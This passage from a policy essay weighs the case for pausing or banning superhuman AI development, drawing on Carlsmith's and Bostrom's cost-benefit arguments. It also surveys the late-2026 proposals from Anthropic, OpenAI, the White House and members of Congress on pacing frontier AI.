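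Supporters of a limit can reply that racing would also concentrate power, in a few companies or in the government that won. A slower pace would give other institutions time to adapt. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, making their work public and setting an expiry date for their powers. These safeguards are sensible, though a patient violator could wait for the powers to expire. The objection about concentrated power is strongest against a joint project and much weaker against a simple cap on training, which gives nobody a more powerful system.

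Surveillance raises a similar concern. Carlsmith calls the apparatus needed to be sure that nobody anywhere is secretly improving AI algorithms "extremely scary in itself". He would rely mainly on controlling chips, and accept that this would not work forever. Using Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast algorithms improve, he calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's chips could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, so catching up would take longer. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that preventing them for decades would be much harder.

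A delay also postpones whatever good safe AI could do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superhuman AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay exposes each of us, on average, to a 0.75% chance of dying before it arrives. The delay is worth it only if the extra year of safety research reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. A year that cut the risk from 20% to 17% would meet that test, but a later year that cut it from 5% to 4.7% would not.

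Bostrom concludes that people alive today would usually gain from a pause of a few years at most, even if the initial risk were very high, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and compares the same reduction in risk with the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. He uses 0.1% a year for that chance, which would make the later year worthwhile too. The result also depends on the remarkable assumption that AI would end death. If it prevented only half of all deaths, the first threshold would fall from 0.75% to about 0.38%.

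These calculations support a pause of several years more clearly than a permanent ban. They also weigh against very strict conditions for ending a pause. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe. That agreement might take decades, and for much of that time each extra year might reduce the danger very little.

Finally, careful countries could lose their lead to less careful ones. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this risk, which could leave an authoritarian government with permanent military dominance. A limit that stopped every country's progress would avoid the problem in principle, but a democracy might obey its own law while a dictatorship cheated, and a shared licensing system could give the dictatorship the leader's methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second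 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of precautions that take a few months, but the MIRI draft estimates that China could catch up in about six months, which leaves little time for a longer American pause.

### The politics in December 2026

Leaders of AI companies moved towards supporting limits during the autumn, but not a ban. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

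Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. The leading company may well gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. This is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei's concerns are insincere or wrong.

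The US government has responded with voluntary commitments. According to press reports at the time, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but which no court can enforce. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. In November, VOA reported, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of military AI. These agreements don't limit what either country may build, but they could make each government slightly more confident about the other's intentions, which cooperation in the stag hunt requires.

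On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a five-part law that includes risk assessments, audits and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, and that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Unlike the release rules already in force, such a wait would apply directly to internal use.

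Anthropic has started with smaller limits. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company can accept these delays while it is ahead of its competitors, and it can drop them at any time.

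OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, supports building smarter AI but calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would need safeguards in place before their systems crossed each successive threshold. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that a company that takes longer to test its systems does not lose to a faster one. OpenAI said its pause in September had hurt it competitively. Companies in this position face the same game as the two states, except that a national government could impose a rule on all the companies.

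Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to separate whether others would comply from whether mutual restraint would be worthwhile, by saying if he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or how it would recognise that it couldn't. On Amodei's first step, Mowshowitz reports that the AI companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

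Casar answered Amodei the same evening by calling again for a ban. When he and Sanders launched their bill, the Associated Press reported that it had endorsements from current employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. It also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

That control ends in January, when Democrats take over both houses after winning the midterm elections (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day, according to The Standard. Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

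Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that local voters passed about 33 of some 45 measures on data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The election was therefore not a vote on superhuman AI. The local votes give politicians a reason to restrict where companies build data centres, which could slow the growth of computing a little, but they don't commit anyone to limiting which AI systems companies may train.

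A Democratic majority can hold hearings and pass a bill, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States is unlikely to adopt a ban before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or a serious incident persuades many Republicans to oppose him. Testing requirements or a waiting period would have a better chance, since the two leading companies have asked for something similar.
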